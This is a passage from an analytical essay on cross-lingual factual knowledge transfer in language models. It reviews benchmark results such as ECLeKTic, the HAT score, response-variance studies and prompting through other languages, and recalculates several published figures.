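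Both scores appear to count the source language as one of the 12 targets. Goldman and colleagues list 4,608 evaluated examples, which include the originals, and their chart of language pairs gives a perfect score wherever source and target are the same. Each fact that a model knows in the source language therefore earns one automatic success, and a model that transferred nothing would still score 100/12, or 8.3 per cent. The score without the source language is:

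corrected score = (12 × transfer score − 100) / 11

For Gemini 2.0 Pro, this is (780 − 100)/11, or 61.8 per cent instead of 65.0. The last column below applies the same correction to every model that the researchers tested in early 2025:

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Transfer score without the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
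| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it matters for the weakest models, such as OLMo 2 7B, which loses almost half its score. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly in the source language, which was 64 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 9 per cent for OLMo. OLMo's transfer score is therefore based on about 36 questions.

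The four closed models gave the right answer in another language for roughly 60 per cent of the facts they knew in the source language, and failed on the rest. This success rate is far higher than separate stores of facts for each language would produce, provided the facts really were missing from text in the other languages.

### Newer models

Scores have risen since then. In Google's announcement of the benchmark in April 2025, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall success of 52.6 per cent and a transfer score of 77.0, or 74.9 without the source language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 model configurations, including these:

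| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 66.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 55.3% | 68.6% |
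| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 53.5% | 80.1% |

These transfer scores leave out the source language, so the 78.0 for Gemini 3 Flash should be compared with 74.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, not 77.0. That comparison is still rough because Bajpai and colleagues used different prompts and a panel of three models as judges. Definitions also differ between papers. Diskind and colleagues count every correct answer in a target language, even when the model didn't know the fact in the source language. The transfer score in a 2025 paper by Piratla and colleagues actually measures overall success.

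The last column corrects a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in any language. There is no gap between languages, but when the model is right in German, it is right in Japanese only half the time, so its transfer score is 50. If its chances on different questions were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and each question's chance were the same in every language, the score would be 67. (Bajpai and colleagues give 43 for this case, but their formula gives 67.) A model can therefore raise its transfer score just by answering more consistently within each language.

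To avoid this, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language. For each question, they recorded the share of correct answers in the source language, s, and the average share in the target languages, t. Their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score is the slope of the line through zero that best fits these pairs:

HAT = Σ(s × t) / Σ(s²)

A model that is equally reliable in every language scores 100 per cent on HAT, even if that reliability is low. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models differ by 7.5 points in transfer score but only by about 2 in HAT. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rises by 12 points but HAT rises by only 3. Much of the apparent progress in transfer therefore came from greater factual knowledge.

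In the table, GPT-OSS-120B was right in the target language in 25.4 per cent of cases, but right in both languages in only about 17 per cent (0.61 × 27.8). So about a third of its correct answers in target languages went with a wrong answer in the source language, where it was supposed to know the fact best. For Gemini 3 Flash, the proportion was only about 12 per cent. Chance variation between attempts probably explains many of GPT-OSS-120B's mismatches, and repeated sampling, which Piratla and colleagues used to study the gap, can measure how many. In other cases, the model may have guessed well or learned the fact elsewhere.

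Many of these models also reason in writing before they answer. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's transfer score fell from 66.0 to 44.9, and its HAT score from 81.7 to 60.4. Reasoning raised accuracy by 8 points in the source language and by 15 in the target languages, as would be expected if the model translated while answering. Bajpai and colleagues did not see the Gemini models translate whole questions into English before responding, but the reasoning was about 15 to 20 per cent longer for questions in a target language.

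About 95 per cent of that reasoning was in English, even when the question was in its source language. A model that reasons in English about a German fact and gets it right has already translated the fact from German. Its German and Japanese answers then both rely on English reasoning, which could narrow the gap between them without any change in how the model stores the fact. The scores without reasoning are therefore more relevant to Anthropic's claim about internal features, and they are lower.

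### Transfer and model size

Goldman and colleagues also used ECLeKTic to test whether larger models share more between languages, running it on seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to about 73 billion parameters. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points over a more than fivefold increase in size. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size and did not level off. The largest models answered more questions correctly in the source language, but the proportion of those they could also answer in other languages hardly grew.

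Gemma 3 shows a similar pattern in the results of Bajpai and colleagues:

| Gemma 3 size | Correct in source language | Correct in target languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.4% | 4.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| 4 billion | 11.5% | 9.6% | 45.8% | 56.4% |
| 12 billion | 17.3% | 15.2% | 56.2% | 64.1% |
| 27 billion | 26.3% | 19.8% | 58.8% | 63.8% |

As model size increased from 12 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 9.0 points in the source language but only 4.6 in other languages. The HAT score did not rise, although its margin of error is wide (about 6 points either way for the largest model).

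These results give some reason to doubt that sharing keeps increasing with scale. They don't contradict Anthropic's measurement, which compared only two models. If transfer rises steeply among small models and then levels off, two models will still differ greatly if one of them is small enough. Extrapolating that difference to much larger models would be a mistake.

However, the transfer score may understate the improvement, because a larger model is tested on a different set of known facts. Suppose a 14-billion-parameter model knows 100 facts and transfers 50 of them. A larger model knows the same 100 and transfers 65, but it also knows 100 more obscure facts and transfers 49 of those. Its overall score is 114/200, or 57 per cent, which is only 7 points higher, although it gained 15 points on the original facts. Calculating the score only for facts that both models know in the source language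 would show whether this happened with Qwen.

### The effect of script

Transfer depends heavily on which two languages are involved. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, Goldman and colleagues found scores ranging from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100 per cent for German facts asked about in Indonesian. The 100 means little by itself, since there are only 16 German questions and the model knew relatively few of the answers in German. But Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages but shares their alphabet, did about as well as they did throughout. Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common, also transferred relatively well to each other.

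Script probably matters because of shared spelling, though differences in topic coverage could also explain its effect. Portuguese topics, for instance, may come up more often in Spanish text than in Japanese text. Coverage is a weaker explanation for Indonesian, since there is no obvious reason for the Indonesian web to cover German dubbing actors or French towns better than the Japanese web does.

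The effect also seems to be specific to recalling facts. Bajpai and colleagues found that the HAT score on ECLeKTic, averaged over all their models, was 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. On school mathematics problems the difference was only 0.5 points, and on multiple-choice exam questions the score was slightly higher between languages with different scripts. One would expect this if models shared concepts such as subtraction across scripts but had trouble connecting two spellings of a rare name. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because arithmetic is taught in every language and a model could have learned it separately in each.

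### Names as a bottleneck

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of names by replacing only the names in target-language ECLeKTic questions with their source-language forms. For example, a Hebrew question about an Indian organisation would contain the organisation's name in Hindi script. For Gemini 2.0 models, this closed 60 to 70 per cent of the accuracy gap between source and target languages, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

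So the models mostly interpreted the foreign-language question correctly, but they often failed to connect an unfamiliar spelling of a name to the fact they had learned under another spelling. This fits the editing experiments, in which a translated question often produced a different key.

Part of this difficulty is built into the benchmark. If nobody has written about a Hindi-only subject in Japanese, its name has no established Japanese spelling, so the translators had to choose one. A Japanese speaker who knew the subject well might hesitate over that spelling too. The result also doesn't rule out separate stores of knowledge for each language, since a name in Hindi script could prompt the model to use its Hindi knowledge even in a Hebrew sentence. But the model would then be using its Hindi store to answer a question phrased in Hebrew, so the stores would be much less separate.

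Consistency on better-known facts depends on names in a similar way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on the 2,619 facts that Wang and colleagues had assembled in 17 languages. They also asked the models to translate the names of each fact's subject and answer, such as France and Paris. Across language pairs, success at translating the subject correlated at more than 0.7 with consistency, which they defined as the number of facts a model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in either. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time.

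A correlation like this could arise simply because a model that is bad at Greek is bad at both tasks. And a model that cannot write "Paris" in Greek will fail to translate it and fail to give it as an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore also changed the questions, adding the subject's English name in brackets after the original one:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
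|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 31% | 27% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 56% | 39% | 55% |

Gemma is trained on many languages, and its larger model relied less on the English name than its smaller one. OLMo is trained mainly on English, and its larger model benefited far more from the English name, probably because it had more English knowledge to draw on. Names are therefore likely to be a small obstacle for a large multilingual model when the subject is as well known as France, but ECLeKTic's subjects are obscure enough that names may remain an obstacle even for the best models.

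### Hints

Goldman and colleagues also tried to help Gemini 2.0 Flash by adding information to the question:

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| An instruction to use knowledge in another language | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The source language and the article's original title | 47.4% | 75.8% |
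| The article's text in the source language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When given the text, the model had little trouble reading in one language and answering in another, so its failures without the text must come mostly from recall. It evidently had some of the knowledge it failed to recall, since just naming the source language helped it recall more. Diskind and colleagues also raised scores on ECLeKTic by having models work through other languages.

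The effect of the title is harder to interpret. It supplies the subject's name in its original spelling, so the gain is consistent with the results on names. But the title can also give away the answer, as in a prompt that asks who dubs Brad Pitt and tells the model to use its knowledge in German about Tobias Meister. The title also helped when questions were asked in the source language. Dividing overall success by the transfer score shows that accuracy there rose from about 55 to 63 per cent. The 13.5-point gain in transfer is therefore probably an overestimate of how much hidden knowledge the hint helped the model recall.

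### Other ways to get the answer right

The case against separate stores depends on the facts being absent, or nearly so, from the model's training text in the target languages. A missing Wikipedia article is weak evidence of that, because the filter looked for whole articles, and a fact could still appear within another article or in newspapers, forums and fan pages. Goldman and colleagues call Wikipedia a proxy and acknowledge that models may learn about these topics from other sources. *LiveCLKTBench* raises the same objection, that leakage "cannot be fully ruled out".

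Hindi is the most obvious concern, because much writing about India is in English. Facts from Hindi Wikipedia make up a sixth of the questions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred them unusually well, with an average score of 78.6 per cent. It averaged only 59.6 per cent when answering in Hindi about facts from other languages. If many of the "Hindi" facts also appeared in English in the model's training data, both the high score and the asymmetry would be easy to explain.

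Piratla and colleagues offer some evidence that models do not store facts separately for each language. One question asks which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a place in India. They found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but models answered correctly in almost every language. Across questions, the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web had little relation to the number in which models answered correctly. Separate storage should produce a clear relationship. The test is crude because it counts languages rather than amounts of text and may miss alternative spellings. It also does not show whether the Pavagadh answer came from Hindi or English.

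A second version of the benchmark also makes leakage look less important. Goldman and colleagues built it from widely read articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, and tested each fact only in languages without the article. These 964 questions concern more popular topics, which people are more likely to mention in other languages. If models succeeded mainly because they had read such mentions, transfer should have been much higher than on the original questions. It was only slightly higher for Gemini 2.0 Pro (67.8 per cent, compared with 65.0) and was lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (56.8 per cent, compared with 60.8).

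Some questions can be answered without knowing the fact they test. One ECLeKTic question asks in which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was located. Anyone who knows that Bremerhaven is a German port can answer it in any language, and so can a model with entirely separate stores of knowledge for each language. The human checks excluded questions that contained their answers, but a question can still make the answer easy to guess.

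Newer models may also have seen the questions and answers in training, because Google published them in all 12 languages in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026. There is no obvious sign that this raised their scores, since Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with a cutoff of January 2025. But the benchmark will become a weaker test of transfer as models train on more recent text.

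Even a clean set of facts could not distinguish shared features from an English pivot. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that a successful model might translate its knowledge implicitly as it answers. Their data could still test a strict pivot, because the 345 questions from the other 11 languages are also asked in English. A fact that a model carries from Hindi to Japanese but cannot give in English would count against such a pivot. Average scores for each pair of languages cannot reveal these facts, but individual answers could if the tester repeated each question often enough to rule out chance.

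## Repeated sampling from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5

When a model gives the right year in Hindi and a wrong one in Hebrew, it may lack the fact in Hebrew or recall it unreliably. Telling these cases apart takes repeated answers, and even those are sometimes not enough. In October 2025, Piratla and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked several models each question ten times per language and studied how much the answers varied. They concluded that the models seldom lacked the fact in the target language, and that most of the gap between languages comes from this variation, or response variance.

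### Scatter around the same answer

One of their examples is the year in which Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded (1992). To illustrate with invented answers, suppose a model nearly always answers 1992 in Hindi, but answers 1992, 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1989 in Hebrew. The Hebrew answers centre on the Hindi one, so the model probably draws on the same stored fact in both languages, but less reliably in Hebrew. If the Hebrew answers were instead 1975, 1978, 1975 and 1971, they would centre on a different year. That would suggest a knowledge barrier, meaning that what the model learned in Hindi is not available to it in Hebrew.

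Piratla and colleagues express this as a statistical model. For each question, the language model gives every possible answer a score, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. In the source language, the scores vary randomly around a set of averages, μ. If the knowledge has transferred, the averages in the target language are μ/τ, with τ greater than 1. The answers keep their order, but their scores are closer together, so the probabilities are more even. If the knowledge has not transferred, the target language has a different set of averages, and another answer may score highest.

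Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a model that picks A 90 per cent of the time in the source language. The two scores then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Dividing that by 5.4 leaves 0.41, which corresponds to picking A 60 per cent of the time. One answer from each language will match in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 per cent of cases. If the target language instead favours B by 60 to 40, the answers match in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42 per cent of cases. These figures are too close to be of much use, but taking a majority vote among several answers in each language separates them:

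| Answers per vote | Agreement if the target language also favours A | Agreement if it favours B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the number of answers increases further, agreement approaches 100 per cent in one case and zero in the other. But ten answers is a small sample for a single question. A model that picks A 60 per cent of the time will pick B more often than A in about one in six sets of ten answers. The method therefore depends on trends over hundreds of questions.

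Piratla and colleagues write that the cause of the extra variance in the target language is unclear, but they suggest a possible explanation. The model's internal state for a question could combine a part that all languages share with a part specific to one language. Training on many languages would teach the model to ignore the language-specific part on average, but not perfectly, and the remaining noise would grow with the distance between the languages. This would fit Anthropic's finding that shared and language-specific features are active together.

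### Ten answers per question

The researchers sampled five models, including versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, on two sets of questions. Goldman and colleagues built the first set, ECLeKTic, from articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia. The second set was a sample of about 2,000 questions from a mixed-language version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each mixed-language question has answer options in several languages. The ordinary MMLU questions served as the source and the mixed-language ones as the target.

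On both sets, the source and target answers became more alike as the researchers combined more of them. They estimate that about 90 per cent of cases on ECLeKTic and 95 per cent on the mixed-language exam fit the same-ranking pattern. They examined some of the exceptions and attributed them to translation errors. In the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival, for example, the name had become something closer to "Rock Cellar". Genuine barriers might therefore be rarer than the estimates imply.

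However, the calculations behind both estimates separate the two patterns poorly. For ECLeKTic, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then counted the share of questions for which averaging several answers brought the source and target embeddings closer. But averaging removes noise whether or not the two sets of answers have the same centre. If the centres are a distance b apart and the noise in a pair of single answers has variance v, the typical distance between averages of n answers is

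√(b² + v/n)

With b = 3 and v = 16, the distance falls from 5 for single answers to 3.3 for averages of ten, although the centres stay 3 apart. With b = 0, it falls from 4 to 1.3. Averaging more answers brings the distance towards zero only when b = 0. The researchers could not use this difference because their embedding tool placed answers in different languages far apart even when they meant the same thing. An embedding may also place two similar names, or 1992 and 1994, at almost the same point, hiding a factual difference.

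The printed formula for the exam estimate does not match its description. Piratla and colleagues describe the estimate as one minus the share of questions on which the most common answers in the two languages differ, which would be a sensible measure. But the formula subtracts the probability of the target language's most common answer from that of the source language's, even when the two answers are different. In the two-answer example, this gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 whether the most common answer in the target language is A or B. The formula may be a slip in the write-up. If the researchers used it as printed, the 95 per cent mostly reflects similar levels of confidence, and a model that confidently gave opposite answers in the two languages would count as a perfect match.

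### Questions answered by a year

A smaller set of ECLeKTic questions, all with a year as the answer, can be scored without embeddings. The average source and target answers again moved closer together as the number of samples grew. Accuracy in the target language also rose, and for three of four models it was eventually not statistically significantly different from accuracy in the source language. This is better evidence than the 90 and 95 per cent figures, because averaging should recover the right answer if the errors are noise, but not if the model lacks the knowledge. But the set is only part of a benchmark with 384 original questions, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

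The convergence of the averages is less convincing than the gain in accuracy, because guesses at a year cluster around plausible values. A model that knew nothing about Kreeda Bharti would probably place a modern Indian sports body in the second half of the twentieth century, and its average guess might fall within a decade or so of 1992. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average source and target years still differed by 8.8 years at best. A few outliers could account for much of that gap, since one answer that is off by a century shifts an average of ten answers by ten years. A useful control would compare the Hebrew answers about Kreeda Bharti with the Hindi answers about a different Indian organisation. If those were equally close, plausible guessing would explain the convergence.

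### Confidence in the source language

Piratla and colleagues measured a language model's confidence as the share of its ten answers that matched the most common one. The more confident the language model was in the source language, the more often its most common answer was the same in the target language. Their own model predicts this, because the division by 5.4 that turns a 90 to 10 split into 60 to 40 also turns 60 to 40 into about 52 to 48, which is nearly even.

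Separate stores of knowledge for each language would also produce this pattern, because a fact that appears on many Hindi pages is more likely to appear on a few Hebrew ones. Researchers could distinguish shared concepts from separate stores by raising a model's confidence in the source language and checking whether its answers in other languages improve. Piratla and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training it for 200 passes over the year questions in their source languages. They found it hard to make the model memorise the answers and regard the result as inconclusive.

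### Adding translations to the question

If the target language is merely noisy, showing the model the same question in several languages at once might average out some of the noise. The researchers tried adding one, three or five translations, none of them in the source language or its script. They also tried asking the model to write one translation itself before answering. The table gives overall success on ECLeKTic (Piratla and colleagues call it a transfer score):

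| Model | Question alone | One translation added | Five translations added | Model translates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 39.2% | 40.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.1% | 23.4% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.4% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0% | 19.9% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 10.3% | 11.5% | 14.9% |

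The paper's text describes a consistent improvement as added translations increase from one to five, but the scores of GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek fell. The abstract gives the largest gain as 12 points, but GPT-5 gained 13.7 when it translated first.

The smaller gains from five added translations are better evidence for noise in the target language than that largest gain. When GPT-5 translated first, its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 55.0 per cent in the target languages but from 53.0 to 66.2 per cent in the source language, so the gap widened. Translating first helped in both, as extra working before an answer often does. With five added translations, the four models with separate figures gained 2.6 to 4.4 points in the target languages and changed little in the source language, by between −2.4 and +1.3 points.

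Even those gains could come from the extra spelling of an unfamiliar name that each translation adds, rather than from averaging out noise. Replacing names had closed most of the gap in Gemini 2.0. For facts from Hindi or Hebrew, one of the added translations could be in English. Liu and colleagues improved recall by adding English names to questions, and they think the English name helps the model match the subject to its internal representation through a pivot language.

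Results on a second benchmark, MultiLoKo, make the English explanation less likely to be complete. Piratla and colleagues used 250 questions that originated in English. Adding five translations raised overall success in all five models tested, by 1.0 to 5.7 points. If they followed the same rule about scripts, none of those translations was in English.

### The knowledge-barrier account

The mixed-language exam comes from *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that did most to establish the opposing view. Chua and colleagues reasoned that a model could do well on a fully French exam by using separately learned French knowledge, so they put each question and its options into a random mix of English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. A model would then have to connect the languages to answer.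 GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8 to 68.6 per cent, and the other 14 models tested also did worse than in English. GPT-4 translated about as well as Google Translate, so poor understanding of the five languages was an unlikely cause. Chua and colleagues concluded that models struggle to use knowledge learned in one language to answer in another.

Part of the drop came from the format. Models did worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language. When only one wrong option was, they did better than when everything was in English. They evidently tended to avoid the option whose language differed from the rest. Showing GPT-4 five worked examples in the same mixed format raised its score to 77.7 per cent. Five examples can't supply the knowledge needed for thousands of other questions, so GPT-4 must already have had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack.

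Random sampling doesn't explain the drop either. Chua and colleagues took the most probable option for open models and ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, which largely removes randomness from the choice of words. A net fall of 13 points therefore means that GPT-4's preferred option changed on at least 13 per cent of questions. Llama 3 8B fell from 60.5 to 48.6 per cent, so its preferred option changed on at least 12 per cent. Piratla and colleagues' figure of 95 per cent would allow a change on only about 5 per cent. Their newer, stronger models could account for the difference, as could the problem with their formula.

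"Noise" can also mean random variation in the scores themselves, which the statistical model allows, for instance with the wording of a question. A preferred answer that changes under one wording and changes back under another would then be noise, even at temperature 0. Asking the same question ten times in the same words cannot average out this noise, so a tester who did only that would mistake it for a barrier. Paraphrasing each question in the target language would help to distinguish the two.

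Chua and colleagues also trained models on English text about Harry Potter and, separately, on English facts about invented authors, and the models still answered best in English. For the invented authors, the researchers scored answers by their word overlap with the English answer, so a correct reply in French would have scored lower. When they trained models on general encyclopedia text in mixed languages, with no apparent Harry Potter content, quiz scores improved in several languages, including English and some languages absent from the training. This looks more like easier access to existing knowledge than new knowledge. A "barrier" of this kind is compatible with a single store of knowledge that the model has trouble reaching for some questions.

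### Other explanations for the scatter

Even if a model's answers in two languages centre on the same value, it may have stored the fact separately in each language. Suppose a model had learned the founding year of Kreeda Bharti from many Hindi pages and, separately, from two or three Hebrew ones. Its Hebrew copy of the fact would be weaker but would still favour 1992. Weak copies would therefore produce the same ranking of answers with flatter probabilities, which is the pattern that Piratla and colleagues take as evidence of transfer. Such copies are less likely given the choice of facts in ECLeKTic and Piratla and colleagues' finding that models often recognised names in languages where those names hardly appear on the web, but the scatter in the answers is not itself evidence against them.

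Hidden reasoning could also make answers in different languages centre on the same value. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 normally reason before they answer, and in the Gemini models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, reasoning improved transfer between languages. If a model reasons in English whether a question is asked in Hindi or Hebrew, its answers may centre on the same year because of that shared language. In models that still allow reasoning to be switched off, sampling without it would rule out this explanation.

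An English pivot would produce the same scatter even if the model wrote no English, because errors in converting the question or the answer would spread the results around one recalled answer. *Can you map it to English?* (2026) reports some evidence of such errors in three language-understanding tasks across 24 languages besides English. Wrong answers tended to occur when middle-layer states were less like the English ones, and copying in the state from the parallel English question could correct the answers. But the shared-feature explanation also predicts these results if the shared space is closest to English.

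Bandarkar and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote Piratla and colleagues' paper, found that open models' answers varied significantly more from run to run in languages with less training text. This supports the claim about greater scatter but does not show where the answers centre.

When a question has several valid answers, changing the language may change how a model ranks them. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled four open models 20 times per question in six languages and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the answer distributions (0 means identical). The average distance was 0.13 for capital cities but 0.41 for occupations and 0.40 for cities of origin. In the two-answer example, flattening alone gives a distance of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm, and a reversed preference gives 0.39 or 0.46.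 The larger distances therefore look more like changed preferences, though a very flat spread over many answers could also produce them.

Manev then asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English and told it to answer from the perspective of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian speaker. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved closer to those it gave in that speaker's language. The answers it preferred in Bulgarian were thus partly available in English too, and the language of the question had affected which ones it chose. So whether rankings differ or match across languages does not settle whether the model has separate stores for them.

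The statistical model also predicts that where a language model is usually wrong in the source language, it should be right more often in the target language, because flattening lowers the probability of the most likely answer and raises the probability of the others. In the two-answer example, a language model that gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time in Hindi should give it 40 per cent of the time in Hebrew. Weak copies and knowledge barriers give no reason to expect this. The ten answers per question that Bajpai and colleagues collected in each language could test the prediction, although the line they fitted assumes that a model which is never right in the source language is never right elsewhere. A tester would need to use half of the source-language answers to pick out the difficult questions and the other half to measure accuracy on them. Otherwise, questions that the model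 got wrong by bad luck in the source language would create the same pattern.

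## Asking a model to work through another language

Repeated sampling keeps the language of a question fixed. Diskind and colleagues instead told models to work in another language before answering, and the models then recalled many facts they had seemed not to know. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from CLIKE, which consists of the Wikidata facts that Ifergan and colleagues had used for editing, and from ECLeKTic, whose facts each come from a single language's Wikipedia. They set Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden reasoning budget to zero so that any reasoning had to appear in the visible answer.

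### Choosing the working language

In the first condition, the model answered directly. In the second, it reasoned in the question's language before answering. In the third, it translated the question into English, answered it in English and translated the answer back.

In the fourth prompt, the researchers warned the model that the knowledge might not exist in English or another popular language. They asked it to consider where the fact probably came from and choose the most suitable language. The model then translated the question into that language, reasoned step by step and translated its answer back. For ECLeKTic, where the source language is known, the researchers also tried telling the model which language to use.

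| Route to the answer | Correct, CLIKE | Correct, ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Thinking in the question's language | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Through English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Through the known source language | not applicable | 51.0% |
| Through a language the model chose | 70.4% | 53.1% |

Thinking in the question's language added about 7 points on CLIKE and 6 on ECLeKTic. Working through English added about 12 and 9, and working through a chosen language added about 16 and 15.

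Oddly, the model's own choice of language did slightly better than the true source language. The difference is only 2 points, and the published standard errors of 0.7 points treat the 4,608 answers as independent, although they concern only 384 facts. If the difference is real, it may be because the model had to reason about the fact's origin before choosing, which may have helped it recall related facts. A fact from Spanish Wikipedia may also be better documented in another language, such as Catalan.

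More computation does not explain the whole gain. When the model reasoned through each CLIKE question thirteen times in the question's own language, the majority answer was right 61.2 per cent of the time, no better than a single attempt. On ECLeKTic, thirteen attempts in the question's language reached 50.6 per cent when the model chose from all its answers, still below a single attempt in a chosen language. The CLIKE result counts against the view that answers in the target language merely vary randomly around the right one, since voting should then have helped on CLIKE too. But voting would not help if an unfamiliar spelling of a name misled the model every time.

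### Explanations for the gain

The working language mattered a good deal. It should matter little if models recalled facts entirely through features shared across languages, so the simplest version of the shared-features explanation is wrong, at least for obscure facts.

A strict English pivot explains the results no better. If the model always worked through English, English should be the best route, and leaving it should only add opportunities for translation errors. But on the ECLeKTic questions asked in English, which test this most directly, some facts were evidently easier to reach through another language. The model answered 44.5 per cent of these questions correctly without any working and 49.2 per cent after thinking in English, compared with 52.9 per cent through the source language and 56.2 per cent through a language it chose.

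Separate stores for each language would produce this pattern. If the model holds a fact only in its Spanish store, translating an Italian question into Spanish gives it access to that store. In one example, the researchers asked the model in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. It named the University of Buenos Aires when routed through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when routed through Spanish.

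Shared features could still explain this result. A model could store a fact once but find it more easily from the wording in which it learned the fact, much as a person may remember a poem from its first line but not from a summary. Spanish would then be a better cue to a shared memory. The editing experiments make this plausible, because a question and its translation often produced very different internal keys.

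The original spelling of a name could be most of that cue. In another example, the model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. Working through English, it turned the name into "Prikon" and found nothing, but working through Spanish, it restored the spelling and answered correctly. The company is called PRECONSA, so the restored name practically contained the answer. Spelling cannot explain the Stiglitz case, because his name is spelled the same in Italian, English and Spanish. But that is one selected example, and it could be a lucky sample.

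The cue might also be geographical. Once a model has written that a fact is probably Argentine, it can rule out many wrong answers, whatever language it reasons in. Goldman and colleagues found that naming the source language improved recall even without an instruction to work in it. A useful control would be to ask the model to consider where a fact comes from and then reason in English. If that improved recall as much as reasoning in Spanish, the choice of language would have contributed little.

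### Telling a model to think in English

An earlier experiment used lighter instructions. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, collected 3,871 multiple-choice questions that called for Chinese, Korean or Arabic factual knowledge, and translated them into English. They then added instructions such as "Think in English" or "Think in Korean", without asking for step-by-step work. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite were:

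| Questions | Original language | Original language, told to think in English | English | English, told to think in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 71.7% | 70.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Korean | 78.1% | 75.2% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| Arabic | 83.8% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 79.1% |

Telling the model to think in English made it slightly worse on questions in the original language, and the same was true of GPT-4o-mini and two open models in all three languages. This is consistent with Diskind and colleagues' finding that English helped on average, because most of the ECLeKTic questions were in a language other than the fact's original one, whereas the Korean questions were already in the most useful language.

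In the other direction, thinking in the original language recovered between an eighth and a third of what Gemini had lost through translation into English. GPT-4o-mini's score changed by less than a point either way. The gains may be smaller than those Diskind and colleagues found because the models did not have to write out a translation, but the multiple-choice format also makes the studies hard to compare.

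Kang and Kim's data cannot show that their prompts shifted the model's internal thought, which is how they describe the effect. The prompts clearly changed the text the model wrote. When they told Gemini to think in Chinese and answer in English, only 28 per cent of its responses were in English.

### Agreement that arises in the text

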